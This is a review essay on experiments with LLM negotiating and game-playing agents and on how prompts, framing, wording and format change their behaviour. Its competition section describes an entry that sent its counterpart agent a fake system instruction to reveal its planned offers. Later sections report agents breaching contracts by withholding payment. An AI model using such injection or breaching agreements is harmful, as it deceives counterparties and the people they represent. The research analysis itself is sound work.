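Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, invited 278 people to write instructions for a negotiating agent and ran 180,098 negotiations between the agents. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the work in 2026. In a preliminary round, 254 agents bargained over the price of a used table. In the final, 197 agents bargained over a used chair, an employment contract and a rental contract. Each agent met every other agent twice, once in each role, so a prompt's average could not be higher because of easier opponents or a better role.

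The average gain in the table negotiations ranged from $3.46 for the weakest prompt to $61.29 for the strongest, counting failed negotiations as zero. All of the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, bargained over the same item and faced the same pool of opponents, so nearly all of this spread must come from the prompts.

However, the set-up gave the prompts unusual influence. Each system prompt began by telling the agent to pretend it had never learned anything about negotiation and to base all of its behaviour on the participant's advice. In pilot tests, Vaccaro and colleagues found that this preface made agents much more likely to follow the participants' instructions. Without it, agents would probably rely more on their default behaviour, and the same advice might have less effect.

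To measure personality, Vaccaro and colleagues had GPT-4.5 rate each prompt from 0 to 100 on two scales. Warmth meant acting friendly, sympathetic or sociable, with empathy for the other side's needs. Dominance meant acting assertive, firm or forceful and advocating one's own interests. A prompt can score high on both. One of the researchers also rated a fifth of the prompts, and the agreement with GPT-4.5 was 0.78 for warmth and 0.76 for dominance, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. For outcomes such as the gain, they then fitted the equation

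outcome = b₀ + b₁ × warmth + b₂ × dominance + error.

Here b₁ is the average difference in outcome between two prompts that are equally dominant but one point apart in warmth.

Across all negotiations, agents with warmer prompts gained more for themselves, created more joint value in the two contract negotiations and left their counterparts more satisfied. Agents with more dominant prompts also gained more in the price negotiations. But among contract negotiations that ended in a deal, warmer agents earned fewer points and more dominant agents earned more. Warm agents therefore did well by reaching more deals, since a failed negotiation was worth nothing in the price negotiations and only 500 of a possible 3,500 points in the contract negotiations.

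It is less clear whether dominance causes negotiations to fail. Vaccaro and colleagues write that dominant agents reached deals less often, but they also report no significant effect of dominance on anything except the value an agent claims. They did find that dominant agents had longer conversations, and that longer conversations more often ended without a deal.

Judging by the transcripts, the prompts changed the agents' manner as intended. Agents with warm prompts asked more questions, thanked their counterparts more often and used more positive language. Agents with dominant prompts expressed less gratitude.

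It is harder to say whether warmth itself produced the better results, because nobody assigned warmth at random. People wrote whole prompts, and those who wrote warm ones may also have given better advice on other matters. Under the rating instructions, advice about opening offers or using one's best alternative to a deal also counts as a sign of dominance, so a prompt could get a high dominance score for competent bargaining advice rather than a forceful personality. Advice on improving the counterpart's satisfaction counts as warmth, and that satisfaction is one of the outcomes. The number of negotiations doesn't solve these problems, since each of the 451 prompts has only one warmth score.

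MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes two entries whose prompts differed in more than warmth. The agent in "The Art of the Deal" was told to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. Counterparts often walked away, and the agent struggled to claim value. The agent in "Therapist 2.0" was told to be a therapist rather than a negotiator, and then to use everything it learned from listening to get "every drop of value" out of the deal. It did well both at reaching deals and at claiming value. The second prompt is warmer, but it also includes a tactic that the first lacks, which is to learn what the other side wants and then use it.

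Instructions about tactics could make a large difference. The overall winner, NegoMate, told its agent to work through its role, priorities and walk-away point before negotiating. Another successful entry, "Inject+Voss", sent its counterpart a fake system instruction to list its planned offers from first to last, then used the answers to bargain. This tactic helped the agent claim value, but the agent ranked in the bottom 12% for counterpart satisfaction. The tactic also works only against models that it deceives, much like the feigned desperation in NegotiationArena.

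Among the 157 participants who can be followed from the preliminary round to the final, average warmth fell and average dominance rose after they saw their results. They may have drawn the wrong lesson from the feedback, or they may have known something about their own prompts that the average relationship does not show.

A small randomised experiment could separate the effect of manner from the effect of bargaining advice. Every prompt would give the same bargaining advice, plus a sentence asking for warmth, a sentence asking for firmness, both or neither. The four versions would negotiate with the same set of counterparts. If the request for warmth still raised the number of deals, that sentence would be the cause.

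### The people who write the instructions

In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) studied both the prompts and the people who wrote them. In their experimental marketplace, people wrote instructions for agents that bought and sold on their behalf. The goods were cars, according to notes on a talk by Imas. The researchers also had people negotiate directly with each other in the same setting.

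Imas, Lee and Misra found that outcomes were, if anything, more spread out between agents than between people, although replacing many different human negotiators with agents might be expected to make results more alike. The gender and personality of the person who wrote an agent's instructions helped considerably to explain how well the agent did, and some of the patterns were the opposite of those in human negotiations. The agents saw only the text of the instructions and were not told the writer's gender or personality, so these differences must have affected the outcome through what people wrote.

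Imas, Lee and Misra use "machine fluency" to mean the ability to make an agent pursue one's own objectives, and they found that it varies with the type of person. According to the notes on the talk, weak prompts set strict limits, such as a minimum or maximum price, while strong prompts gave a rich set of instructions.

The person who writes a prompt is therefore a source of variation in an experiment. A research team that writes one "tough" prompt and one "friendly" prompt has tested only one version of each. It could instead ask ten people to write both and check whether the tough prompt beats the friendly one for most of them. It should also ask the writers what they wanted, since a seller who wants to get rid of a car by Friday may be well served by an agent that sells it quickly at a low price.

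Anthropic found that instructions had much less influence in Project Deal, an office marketplace in which agents traded employees' belongings. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes, and the answers shaped the agent's system prompt. One employee wanted to be thought of as nice and "not a haggler", while another wrote that the agent should "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Afterwards, Claude read the interviews and sorted the employees by whether they had asked for aggressive bargaining.

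| Outcome | Estimated effect of aggressive instructions | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an item sells | +5.2 percentage points | 0.43 |
| Seller's price, allowing for the asking price | About +$1 | 0.275 |
| Price that a buyer pays | +$0.56 | 0.778 |

Aggressive sellers appeared to get about $6 more per item before Anthropic controlled for asking prices. But their owners had also set asking prices about $26 higher on average, which accounts for almost all of the gap. Because owners tell the agent their asking price, that price may have influenced the sale more than the instruction to be aggressive did, although owners of better goods would also ask for more.

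Anthropic concludes that the choice of model mattered much more than the instructions. A buyer with Claude Opus 4.5 paid $2.45 less for the same item than a buyer with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The estimate for aggressive buyers is close to zero, but its p-value implies a standard error of about $2, which gives a 95% confidence interval from a saving of about $3.30 to an extra cost of about $4.50. That range includes a saving as large as the one from the better model. The same calculation for sales gives a range from 8 points fewer to 18 points more. Project Deal found no effect of aggressive instructions, but it couldn't rule out one large enough to matter to an owner.

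Anthropic also argues that poor instruction-following doesn't explain the result, and cites an agent that played an exasperated cowboy throughout its sales. This shows that Claude could keep up a style of speech. To show that it followed "lowball at first", Anthropic would have to compare the first offers of aggressive and non-aggressive buyers. The owners also chose their own instructions, so those who asked for hard bargaining may have differed from the others in what they bought and sold.

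Anthropic notes some tension between its results and those of Imas, Lee and Misra, but both could be right. Project Deal tested only whether aggressive instructions mattered, while in *Agentic Interactions* any part of what the writers wrote could have affected the outcome. The competition differs from Project Deal in more ways: its participants revised detailed prompts over several rounds, its model was weaker, and its agents received a preface with an instruction to rely on the prompts. Any of these differences might explain why prompts mattered so much there.

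### Deleting the instruction to maximise profit

In *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a more basic instruction. Their agents, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, played a game in which a seller can adapt a machine to one buyer's needs. Adapting the machine costs the seller $8,000 and raises its value to the buyer from $10,000 to $22,000. The machine is worth nothing to anyone else.

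Without a contract, the buyer names a price after the seller has decided whether to adapt, and the seller can only accept or reject it. Suppose the seller has adapted and the buyer offers 1. The seller accepts, because that leaves it with 1 − 8 = −7 instead of the −8 it would get by rejecting. A seller that foresees this won't adapt, and the two sides miss a net gain of 22 − 10 − 8 = 4. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

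An option contract can solve this problem. The buyer gets the right to buy the machine at 15, and no other sale is possible. The buyer will pay 15 for an adapted machine worth 22 but not for an unadapted one worth 10, so the seller adapts and earns 15 − 8 = 7. The seller loses this protection if the buyer can let the option lapse and then offer its own price, because the buyer can offer 1 again.

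People don't follow this logic strictly. According to Yao and colleagues, Hoppe and Schmitz (2011) found that human sellers invested in 41.5% of pairs without a contract, 90.9% with the strict option and 67.2% with the renegotiable one. The agents did follow it. In the main experiment, sellers adapted in all 288 games with the strict option and in none of the 864 games that had no contract, a renegotiable option, or no contract plus a sentence naming 15 as a common reference price. In a fifth condition, with a fixed price of 15, every buyer refused to sign.

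The prompts for these games told each agent to maximise its own side's monetary profit, which might explain such strict play. Yao and colleagues therefore ran a separate experiment that removed that instruction from the prompts in half of the games. It covered three of the conditions (no contract, the strict option and the renegotiable option) and 96 business scenarios. Opus sold to Sol in half of the games and bought from Sol in the other half. Each condition had 192 games with the instruction and 192 without it.

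Yao and colleagues also dropped the main experiment's requirement that sellers state their expected revenue with and without adapting before they decided. They removed it from both halves of the new experiment because it could prompt a seller to work out the profitable choice even without an instruction to seek profit.

Investment was the same with or without the instruction. Sellers adapted in every game with the strict option and in no game with the other two arrangements. Without the instruction, the agents still had a role, such as sales agent for a named company, and the rules still listed what each side would earn. In one of the two wordings, the rules still called these amounts profit. The other wording did not and gave the same results, so that word can't explain why investment didn't change. The role and the listed payoffs were apparently enough for these two models to act as profit-maximisers.

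Comparing the two wordings is a small test of whether phrasing matters. One uses "adapt" where the other uses "customize", and nearly every other sentence differs too, including the one about profit. Yao and colleagues used each wording for half of the scenarios in the main experiment, and the investment outcomes were identical under both.

However, a small effect is hard to detect when results are exactly 0% and 100%. Suppose a seller without the instruction has a 0.03% chance of adapting, and some change to the prompt multiplies its odds by about seven. The chance rises to about 0.21%, so a run of 192 games would still most likely show no adaptation. For a seller that starts at 50%, the same multiplication raises the chance to 88%, which would be easy to detect. The experiment rules out a large change in how often these agents invest, but it provides much less evidence about how strongly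 the instruction affects a decision that is otherwise close.

There is a hint of such a pull in the choice both sides make before each game about whether to take part. In games without a contract, Sol declined as a seller in 6 of 96 games when it lacked the profit instruction, and never when it had it. These sellers gained very little by taking part, because the Opus buyers offered 1 in each of the 90 games that went ahead, and an offer of 0 would have made taking part and declining equally good. If the instruction matters, its effect should show in a choice this close. In a paired comparison, six refusals against none would arise by chance about 3% of the time, but one such result is weak evidence when several decisions could have shown a difference.

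Yao and colleagues also showed that the agents were responding to the payoffs, not just reciting a textbook answer. They changed the numbers so that the buyer would exercise the option even on an unadapted machine, which meant adapting would only lower the seller's payoff. None of the 48 sellers in these games adapted. Instructions may have less effect on agents that work out their payoffs this reliably than on the supply-chain agents of Liang and Xu, which barely responded to a drop in patience from 0.9 to 0.7.

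In another part of the study, which allows a comparison between models, the agent is a buyer that chooses how much to invest and then offers a price to an automated seller. Half of the prompts added a sentence stating that the seller accepts any price of at least 0.5, which a careful reader could work out from the rest of the prompt. The table shows how much less an agent earned, on average, than the 137 it would have averaged with the best possible play.

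| Model | Loss without the sentence | Loss with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 31.8 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 88.9 | 37.2 |

A test on only the two larger models would have shown no effect from the sentence. Yet the sentence raised the payoff of GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model that had been offering far too much, by more than a third of the best possible payoff. The sentence is a hint about the counterpart rather than an order, but instructions can also affect some models and not others.

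### Instructions to keep a contract

In the hold-up games, the rules enforce whatever the agents sign. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) tested agents whose contracts are not enforced. A customer and a supplier agree on a catering contract in ordinary language. Over the next eleven weeks, the customer decides how much to pay and the supplier decides how much to deliver. If one side breaks the contract, the other can stop cooperating.

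The basic prompts told the agents to maximise their utility, meaning profit for the supplier, and the value of the goods plus leftover money for the customer. To test whether agents keep contracts, Sajja and colleagues gave them prepared contracts and paired them with programs, one of which keeps to the contract as long as the other side does. Against that program, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract in 90% of its games as a customer, typically by withholding the last payment after all the goods had arrived. It gained from this, earning 366 on average, compared with 344 for a program that kept to the contract. As suppliers, Claude Opus 5 broke the contract in 42% of games, GPT-5.6 Sol in 29% and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 16%.

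Sajja and colleagues then added one instruction at a time to the basic prompt. Most additions had no significant effect, but telling the agent not to break the contract first and telling it that the two sides would deal with each other again each had a large effect on breaches. Under guidance of this kind, breach rates fell from between 16% and 90% to between 2.8% and 13.1%. The lowest rate was close to the minimum possible, because deliveries sometimes fail by chance, and a supplier program designed to comply also ended up in breach in 2.8% of its games.

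The counterpart was a fixed program, so the fall must have come from the agents that received the new text. The fall was intended, but it wasn't profitable within the game. With both kinds of guidance in the prompt, customers earned roughly as much as the compliant program, and suppliers earned substantially less. The exception was Gemini 3.6 Flash, which as a customer still earned more than the program because it kept breaking contracts. An owner might still prefer the obedient agent, since a real customer that withholds payments can lose its suppliers or be sued.

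One of the two successful instructions forbids the agent to break the contract first, so an agent that complies is obeying an order. The other tells the agent that the parties will meet again, which gives even a selfish agent a reason to keep the contract, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The patience numbers discussed earlier also describe the future in a way that changes what a rational player should do. However, the agent might be reacting to the sentence's cooperative tone rather than to incentives. An experimenter could test this by varying the stated chance of another contract, say 10% or 90%. An agent that responds to incentives should break fewer contracts at 90% than at 10%.

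In a third test, Sajja and colleagues told the agents to include clauses specifying what should happen if, for instance, a delivery fell short. None of the contracts had such clauses under the basic prompt. The agents added them when instructed, but the contracts became hardly more complete, and the chance that both sides could keep their contracts barely improved. The agents therefore didn't get the benefit that contract theory predicts from such clauses.

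Many additions had no significant effect, but these results also call for caution. In the basic version of the negotiations, each of the three models played each role 54 times, across six environments that ranged from no randomness to a great deal of it. Comparisons of that size can miss moderate effects. Advice also can't add much when agents already follow it most of the time. Under the basic prompt, for example, at least 96.5% of customers' proposals were feasible. Only 69% to 89% of suppliers' proposals were feasible, so the same advice about feasibility could have helped suppliers far more.

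## Testing changes of story, wording and format that leave the payoffs alone

An instruction such as "do not break the contract first" gives an agent a reason to act differently, but a new story around the same payoffs, a different name for a move or a bulleted list in place of a paragraph usually doesn't. If the agent's choices change anyway, part of the result comes from how the experimenter happened to write the prompt.

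### Checking that two prompts describe the same game

For games in which two players each choose one move at the same time, Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, give a formal definition of a payoff-preserving change. Let u₁(a₁, a₂) and u₂(a₁, a₂) be the two players' payoffs when they choose the moves a₁ and a₂. A rewritten prompt renames these moves ℓ₁(a₁) and ℓ₂(a₂) and lists payoffs v₁ and v₂. The two prompts describe the same game if every old move corresponds to exactly one new move, with none left over, and

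vᵢ(ℓ₁(a₁), ℓ₂(a₂)) = uᵢ(a₁, a₂)

for both players and every pair of moves.

For example, an experimenter might turn the prisoner's dilemma into a story about two shops, so that "cooperate" becomes "keep the price high" and "defect" becomes "cut the price". Checking that the story keeps the original payoffs means comparing eight numbers, two for each of the four combinations of moves. Suppose the experimenter adds, for realism, that a price war costs each shop 2 in legal fees. If both shops cut prices, each then gets −1 instead of 1. A shop facing a price-cutter now does better to keep its own price high, because it gets 0 instead of −1. The added sentence changes the game from the prisoner's dilemma to chicken, also known as snowdrift.

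In bargaining, the players move in turns and may know different things, so the experimenter also has to compare who moves when, how many rounds there are, what each side knows and what happens if there is no deal. For example, "You have ten rounds" and "negotiate until you agree" describe different games even if the price limits are the same.

The definition is stricter than it needs to be, because multiplying every payoff by ten breaks the equation even though a player that only wants more points has no reason to change its moves. It is also lenient in that it covers only the numbers, not anything else the prompt suggests about them.

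### A new story around the same numbers

The best-known demonstration used models that are now old. In *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models and the Role of Game Structure versus Contextual Framing*, Lorè and Heydari (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2 play four one-round games, each set in five stories. In one story the players were chief executives at a business meeting, and in another they were friends looking for a compromise. Each model played each combination of game and story 300 times.

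The table shows how often the models cooperated, with the business story first and the friends story second. In snowdrift, cooperating is the better reply to a defector. In the stag hunt, the best reply is to match the other player's choice. In the prisoner's delight, cooperating gives the higher payoff whatever the other player does.

| Game | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | LLaMa-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 9% → 32% | 0% → 99% | 3% → 91% |
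| Snowdrift | 13% → 34% | 0% → 99% | 14% → 93% |
| Stag hunt | 17% → 34% | 82% → 100% | 57% → 100% |
| Prisoner's delight | 19% → 43% | 100% → 100% | 86% → 100% |

These rates are approximate because Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues had to reconstruct them from the published charts. The article did not include the results of individual games. An error of a few points would hardly matter for GPT-4, which went from never cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma to almost always cooperating.

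GPT-3.5 changed less than the other two models, but it cooperated in only 19% or 43% of games in the prisoner's delight, where cooperating always gives the higher payoff. A model's answers can stay steady across stories because the game has little effect on them. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues therefore treat their robustness score, which uses a distance measure called the Jensen-Shannon divergence, as a measure of reliability, not skill.

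### Stating the payoffs in numbers

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 1,535 scenarios about risks from AI, each built on one of six simple games. The stories themselves describe the payoffs. In one scenario, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same decision. The text uses words rather than numbers to describe which outcomes are better or worse for the minister, and their order matches a prisoner's dilemma.

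Cobben and colleagues scored the models' choices in two ways. Nash accuracy counts choices that fit a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which neither player could gain by switching alone. Utilitarian accuracy counts choices that lead to the highest total payoff for the two players. The two standards conflict in the prisoner's dilemma, because the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to defect, but the highest total comes from both cooperating.

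The researchers then added the numerical payoffs to the prisoner's dilemma and chicken stories. Averaged over 14 models, Nash accuracy rose by 7.7 percentage points and utilitarian accuracy fell by 10.6. Utilitarian accuracy fell by 15 to 30 points for the GPT-5 family, Gemini 3 Flash and two small open models, but hardly changed for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. Grok 4.1 Fast moved in the opposite direction.

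In a third version, Cobben and colleagues removed the story and left only the payoffs. The models chose the equilibrium move in about 91% of 490 prisoner's dilemmas. In the versions with a story and no numbers, both players cooperated in 47% of games on average.

Strictly speaking, neither of these changes preserves the payoffs. The original stories only rank the outcomes, so adding numbers adds information. In the prisoner's dilemma, this shouldn't affect a rational player, because the ranking alone makes defecting the better move. In chicken it might, since a player who is unsure what the other will do needs to know how bad a collision is.

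Removing the story is a bigger change because it also removes the people outside the game. An arms race endangers people who don't appear in the payoff table, and a model that limits its weapons may be taking them into account. The fall in cooperation may therefore show that models respond to consequences the payoffs don't include. Still, a researcher who tested only the bare numbers would overestimate how often the same models defect when given a story.

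### Names for the moves

A smaller change is to rename the moves while still showing the payoffs. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, using a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0. They had Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each play against itself, and ran every condition 30 times.

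The standard version called the moves "Cooperate" and "Defect". A moral version gave the agents a choice between cooperating fairly and exploiting the other person. A third version described cooperating as "safer but vulnerable" and defecting as riskier, with a higher potential reward. All three had the same payoffs and told the agents to maximise their own total.

| Change in cooperation, in percentage points | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
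|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard to moral | +19.3 | +0.8 | −9.0 | +2.2 |
| Standard to risk | +4.7 | +3.3 | −7.5 | −6.7 |

For GPT-5.2, only the moral version made a statistically significant difference. Both of Gemini's changes could be due to chance, even though they are larger than DeepSeek's significant changes. Gemini's results must have varied more from run to run, so 30 runs gave a less precise estimate.

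The risk version passes the formal test, but its description of the moves is misleading. Cooperating can leave a player with 0, while defecting always yields at least 1, so defecting is safer by the usual standard of the worst possible result. An agent that relied on the description could cooperate to avoid risk. The experimenter therefore has to check both the payoff table and every comment in the prompt about the moves.

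Even a single letter can affect how a model plays. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026), open models played repeated games with two moves, A and B, against an opponent that chose between its moves with fixed probabilities. The researchers used a linear probe, a simple statistical model that extracts information from a language model's internal activity, to estimate what the model had inferred about its opponent. They then worked out which move would have the best payoff if that inference were right.

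When the best move was A, the model often gave it a probability above 90%. When the best move was B, the model gave it a much lower probability, which varied widely. The model still preferred A when B was listed first, so the preference followed the letter rather than the order. Writing the model's own inference about the opponent into the prompt reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

A model's preference for a letter can look like a preference for a strategy. Suppose a model with no preference between cooperating and defecting chooses the move labelled A 60% of the time. If A always means "cooperate", the experimenter will measure 60% cooperation, and if A always means "defect", 40%. Swapping the letters in half of the games gives the correct average of 50% and reveals the bias toward A.

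### The order in which information appears

Sobotka and colleagues also moved the information about the opponent's possible strategies from after the game history to before it. The probes recovered the opponent's type about equally well either way. The result was similar in a poker game after the researchers rearranged the blocks of the prompt and labeled the cards with letters instead of numbers.

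These tests measured what the models had inferred, not which moves they made. The letter bias shows that a model can infer the same thing about its opponent under two prompts and still choose differently. Sobotka and colleagues also retold the matrix games as decisions by a chief executive, following Lorè and Heydari, and again measured inferences. Their main conclusions held, although the smaller models became much worse at working out the opponent's strategy. This test does not contradict the large effect of the business story on the older models' moves.

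Cobben and colleagues measured models' moves in games where two players gain by choosing the same option without talking to each other. The models succeeded in about 85% of games, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. Shuffling the order of the options lowered the success rate by 10.5 percentage points on average, but by only 3 to 6 points for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

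In this kind of game, choosing the first option is a sensible strategy if both players see the same list, because each can expect the other to notice which option comes first. The strategy fails only when the lists may differ. The shuffled version therefore measures how much the models relied on the order, but relying on it was not necessarily a mistake in the original version. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the order of the options gives a player no reason to prefer either one.

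### Rewriting a persona as a list or a table

Rewording doesn't always affect behaviour. In Yao and colleagues' hold-up games, sellers made the same investment decisions under two wordings that differed in nearly every sentence. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, a change that looks much smaller than that had the largest effects.

Both agents received the same strategic persona, a short text about how to play, in one of three formats. The prose version described "a strategic participant focused on maximizing your long-term payoff", who studies the opponent for patterns to exploit and adjusts its strategy "to gain advantage while staying competitive". The second version gave the same points in four bullets, and the third put them in a table with rows labeled "Goal", "Observation focus", "Strategy" and "Style".

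GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of its choices with the prose persona and 23.0% with the bullets. The difference is 75.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 62.0 to 88.3, so chance can't plausibly explain it. The agents' average payoff was close to 3 points per round with the prose persona and 1.48 points lower with the bullets.

| Change in cooperation, in percentage points | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
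|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose to bullets | −75.2 | −77.7 | −35.7 | −1.3 |
| Prose to table | −1.2 | −14.3 | −36.0 | −7.7 |
| Bullets to table | +74.0 | +63.3 | −0.3 | −6.3 |

For three of the four models, format had a larger maximum effect than renaming the moves. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the largest effects were 77.7 points for format and 3.3 for renaming. DeepSeek was the exception, with 7.7 points for format and 8.8 for renaming. An experimenter can't assume that a change is harmless just because a human reader would barely notice it.

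The prose and the bullets may not mean the same thing. In the prose, "staying competitive" comes at the end of a sentence about adjusting one's strategy. In the list, "Stay strategic and competitive" has its own line and is the last instruction in the persona, so a reader might reasonably think the list puts more weight on competing. The prose also describes who the agent is, whereas the bullets are all commands.

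The table helps test this explanation because it contains the same four phrases as the bullets. For GPT-5.2, moving these phrases into a table raised cooperation by 74 points, almost to the level of the prose version, so their wording can't explain the low cooperation under the bullets. Gemini cooperated about as much with the table as with the bullets, and much more with the prose, so for Gemini the rewording or the loss of full sentences could be the cause.

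The bullets and the table still differ in more than layout, because the table adds labels. Next to the label "Style", "Stay strategic and competitive" may suggest a manner of playing, while the command alone sounds more like a goal. To test layout by itself, an experimenter could take the four sentences of one persona and change only the line breaks and bullet marks.

The way unreadable replies were recorded could also have affected the results. If the controlling program could not read an agent's reply after one retry, it recorded "Defect", so a format that produced more unreadable replies would appear to make agents less cooperative. Counting the failed replies in each condition would show whether this happened, and recording them as missing would avoid the problem.

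None of the three formats gives the "correct" cooperation rate. The agents knew that the game would last ten rounds, so two players who care only about points should both defect in round ten, when nobody can punish them afterwards. Knowing this, they have no reason to cooperate in round nine either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. GPT-5.2 with the prose persona didn't play this way, since even if all its defections had come in the last round, it would have cooperated in about 82% of last rounds. The bullets brought it closer to the theory but cut its earnings by about half.

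Comparing the naming and format experiments suggests that GPT-5.2 is sensitive to more than bullets. In the naming experiment, the moral names raised its cooperation by 19.3 points, so it cooperated at most 80.7% of the time under the standard names. With the same prose persona, it cooperated 98.2% of the time in the format experiment. Cooperation under two prompts that both look neutral therefore differed by at least 17 points, although chance may account for some of the gap. One visible difference is that the standard prompt in the naming experiment ends by telling the agent to maximise its total points, while the basic prompt in the format experiment asks for "a reasonable action".

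Ye and colleagues also varied whether agents saw the game's history as a table or as sentences, and with or without summary statistics. The largest difference between formats was 6.2 points for GPT-5.2, 2.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 13.8 for Gemini and 1.0 for DeepSeek. Only the difference for GPT-5.2 was statistically significant. Format effects therefore depend on which part of the prompt changes as well as on the model.

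Format also mattered outside the prisoner's dilemma. In a simulated social network of 100 agents, Ye and colleagues wrote each agent's profile either as bullets or as prose. GPT-5.2's agents chose the same type of action, such as replying or reposting, in 99.7% of matched decisions, but they addressed the same person in only 55.1%. Agents with prose profiles interacted more often with agents who held different opinions, by about 5 percentage points. Here too, the profiles weren't fully equivalent, because the bulleted version gave the agent's opinion as a number from −2 to 2 with a key, while the prose version put it in words.

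### Why the effect changes in self-play

In the experiments above, both agents received the new persona. Ye and colleagues also had each model play against four fixed programs. One always cooperates, one always defects and one chooses at random. The fourth, tit-for-tat, cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move.

For each program, the researchers measured how much the new format changed the model's cooperation rate. They ignored the direction of the change and averaged the four sizes. They then subtracted this average from the size of the change in self-play:

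A = S(self-play) − S(fixed programs).

If A is positive, the format matters more when the model faces a copy of itself, and if A is negative, it matters less. The table gives both sizes in percentage points.

| Model | Prose or bullets: fixed programs | Prose or bullets: self-play | Prose or table: fixed programs | Prose or table: self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 58.9 | 1.2 |
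| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.5 | 77.7 | 42.9 | 14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.0 | 35.7 | 7.4 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.1 | 1.3 | 5.5 | 7.7 |

Self-play increased the effect of switching from prose to bullets for GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini, but reduced it for DeepSeek. To see how an effect can grow, suppose an agent defects without provocation 2% of the time, cooperates otherwise, and defects for the rest of the game once its opponent has defected. Against a program that always cooperates, it cooperates 98% of the time. If a change of format raises unprovoked defections to 20%, its cooperation rate falls 18 points, to 80%.

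If two such agents play each other for ten rounds, a single defection by either one soon leads both to defect for good. They cooperate about 84% of the time when unprovoked defections are rare and about 25% when they are common, a difference of nearly 60 points. The format has the same direct effect on each agent as before, but each now also responds to the other's defections.

The choice of programs also affects the comparison. Against a program that always defects, the agents in this example would defect from the second round onwards under either format, so the format could make little difference. Including such a program lowers the average for fixed opponents. A different set of four programs could change A even if the model behaved the same way.

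Changing prose to a table gives almost the opposite result for two of the models. GPT-5.2's cooperation rate changed by an average of 58.9 points against the fixed programs, but by only 1.2 points against itself. Claude's change was also smaller in self-play. An experimenter who tested GPT-5.2 only in self-play would have seen almost no difference between prose and tables. Anyone who plans to use an agent against varied opponents therefore needs to test it against them.

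Ye and colleagues also described the opponent differently in the two kinds of game. In games against programs, they told the agent that its opponent followed "a fixed external policy". In self-play, they described the opponent as a model-driven player "with the same prompt framing". An agent that knows its opponent has the same prompt may expect it to make the same choice, and cooperate for that reason. To isolate the effect of interaction, the researchers would have to describe the opponent the same way in both.

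### Another language, and other words for one sentence

Translating a bargaining game changes almost every word of the conversation but should, in principle, leave the game itself unchanged. *The Language of Bargaining* (Sinha, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), listed in the programme of the machine-learning conference ICML, compared English with Hindi, Punjabi and Gujarati. It paired four older models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku) in every combination of two different models, in both roles. With three types of game and 30 repetitions of each condition, this made 4,320 games.

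The main instructions were always in English. For the three Indian languages, the researchers added a sentence telling the agent to speak and bargain only in that language. The agents mostly obeyed, with roughly 90% to 98% of their messages in the right language. The English prompt had no equivalent sentence, so the comparison combines the effect of the language with the effect of an additional instruction. Adding a sentence that asked the agents to bargain only in English would have separated the two.

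Language clearly affected some results in the ultimatum game. Responders accepted 93.1% of the time in English, 84.4% in Gujarati and 86.7% in Punjabi. The rate in Hindi was 88.3%, which was not significantly different from English statistically. Proposers' opening offers averaged 38.0 in Punjabi and 43.3 in English. Games in all three Indian languages also took longer than games in English.

Language seems to affect the payoffs less than the acceptance rates suggest. The two players' average payoffs add up to 98.3 in English and 93.9 in Gujarati. If they were dividing 100 units, as in the example Sinha and colleagues give, about 98% and 94% of the money reached the players. Neither proposers' nor responders' average payoffs differed significantly between English and any of the other languages.

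In the buying and selling game, the two sides' average gains add up to 20, so the buyer's share is the buyer's average gain divided by 20.

| Language | Average buyer gain | Buyer share |
|---|---|---|
| English | 12.88 | 64% |
| Gujarati | 12.07 | 60% |
| Hindi | 11.78 | 59% |
| Punjabi | 11.83 | 59% |

Sinha and colleagues found no significant difference between any of these splits, but that isn't strong evidence that language has no effect on them. The published averages and spreads give a rough 95% interval for the difference between Hindi and English that runs from about 14 points less for the buyer to about 3 points more. The true effect could be zero or large enough to matter to a buyer.

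The spreads also show that some agents must have agreed to prices at which one side lost money. In English, the buyer's gain averaged 12.88, with a standard deviation of 12.39. If every price had been between the seller's minimum and the buyer's maximum, gains would have been between 0 and 20, and with that average their standard deviation could not have been higher than about 9.6. The same is true for the other languages, although only narrowly for Gujarati. A few such deals can shift an average, as they did with GPT-4o-mini in the supply-chain contracts.

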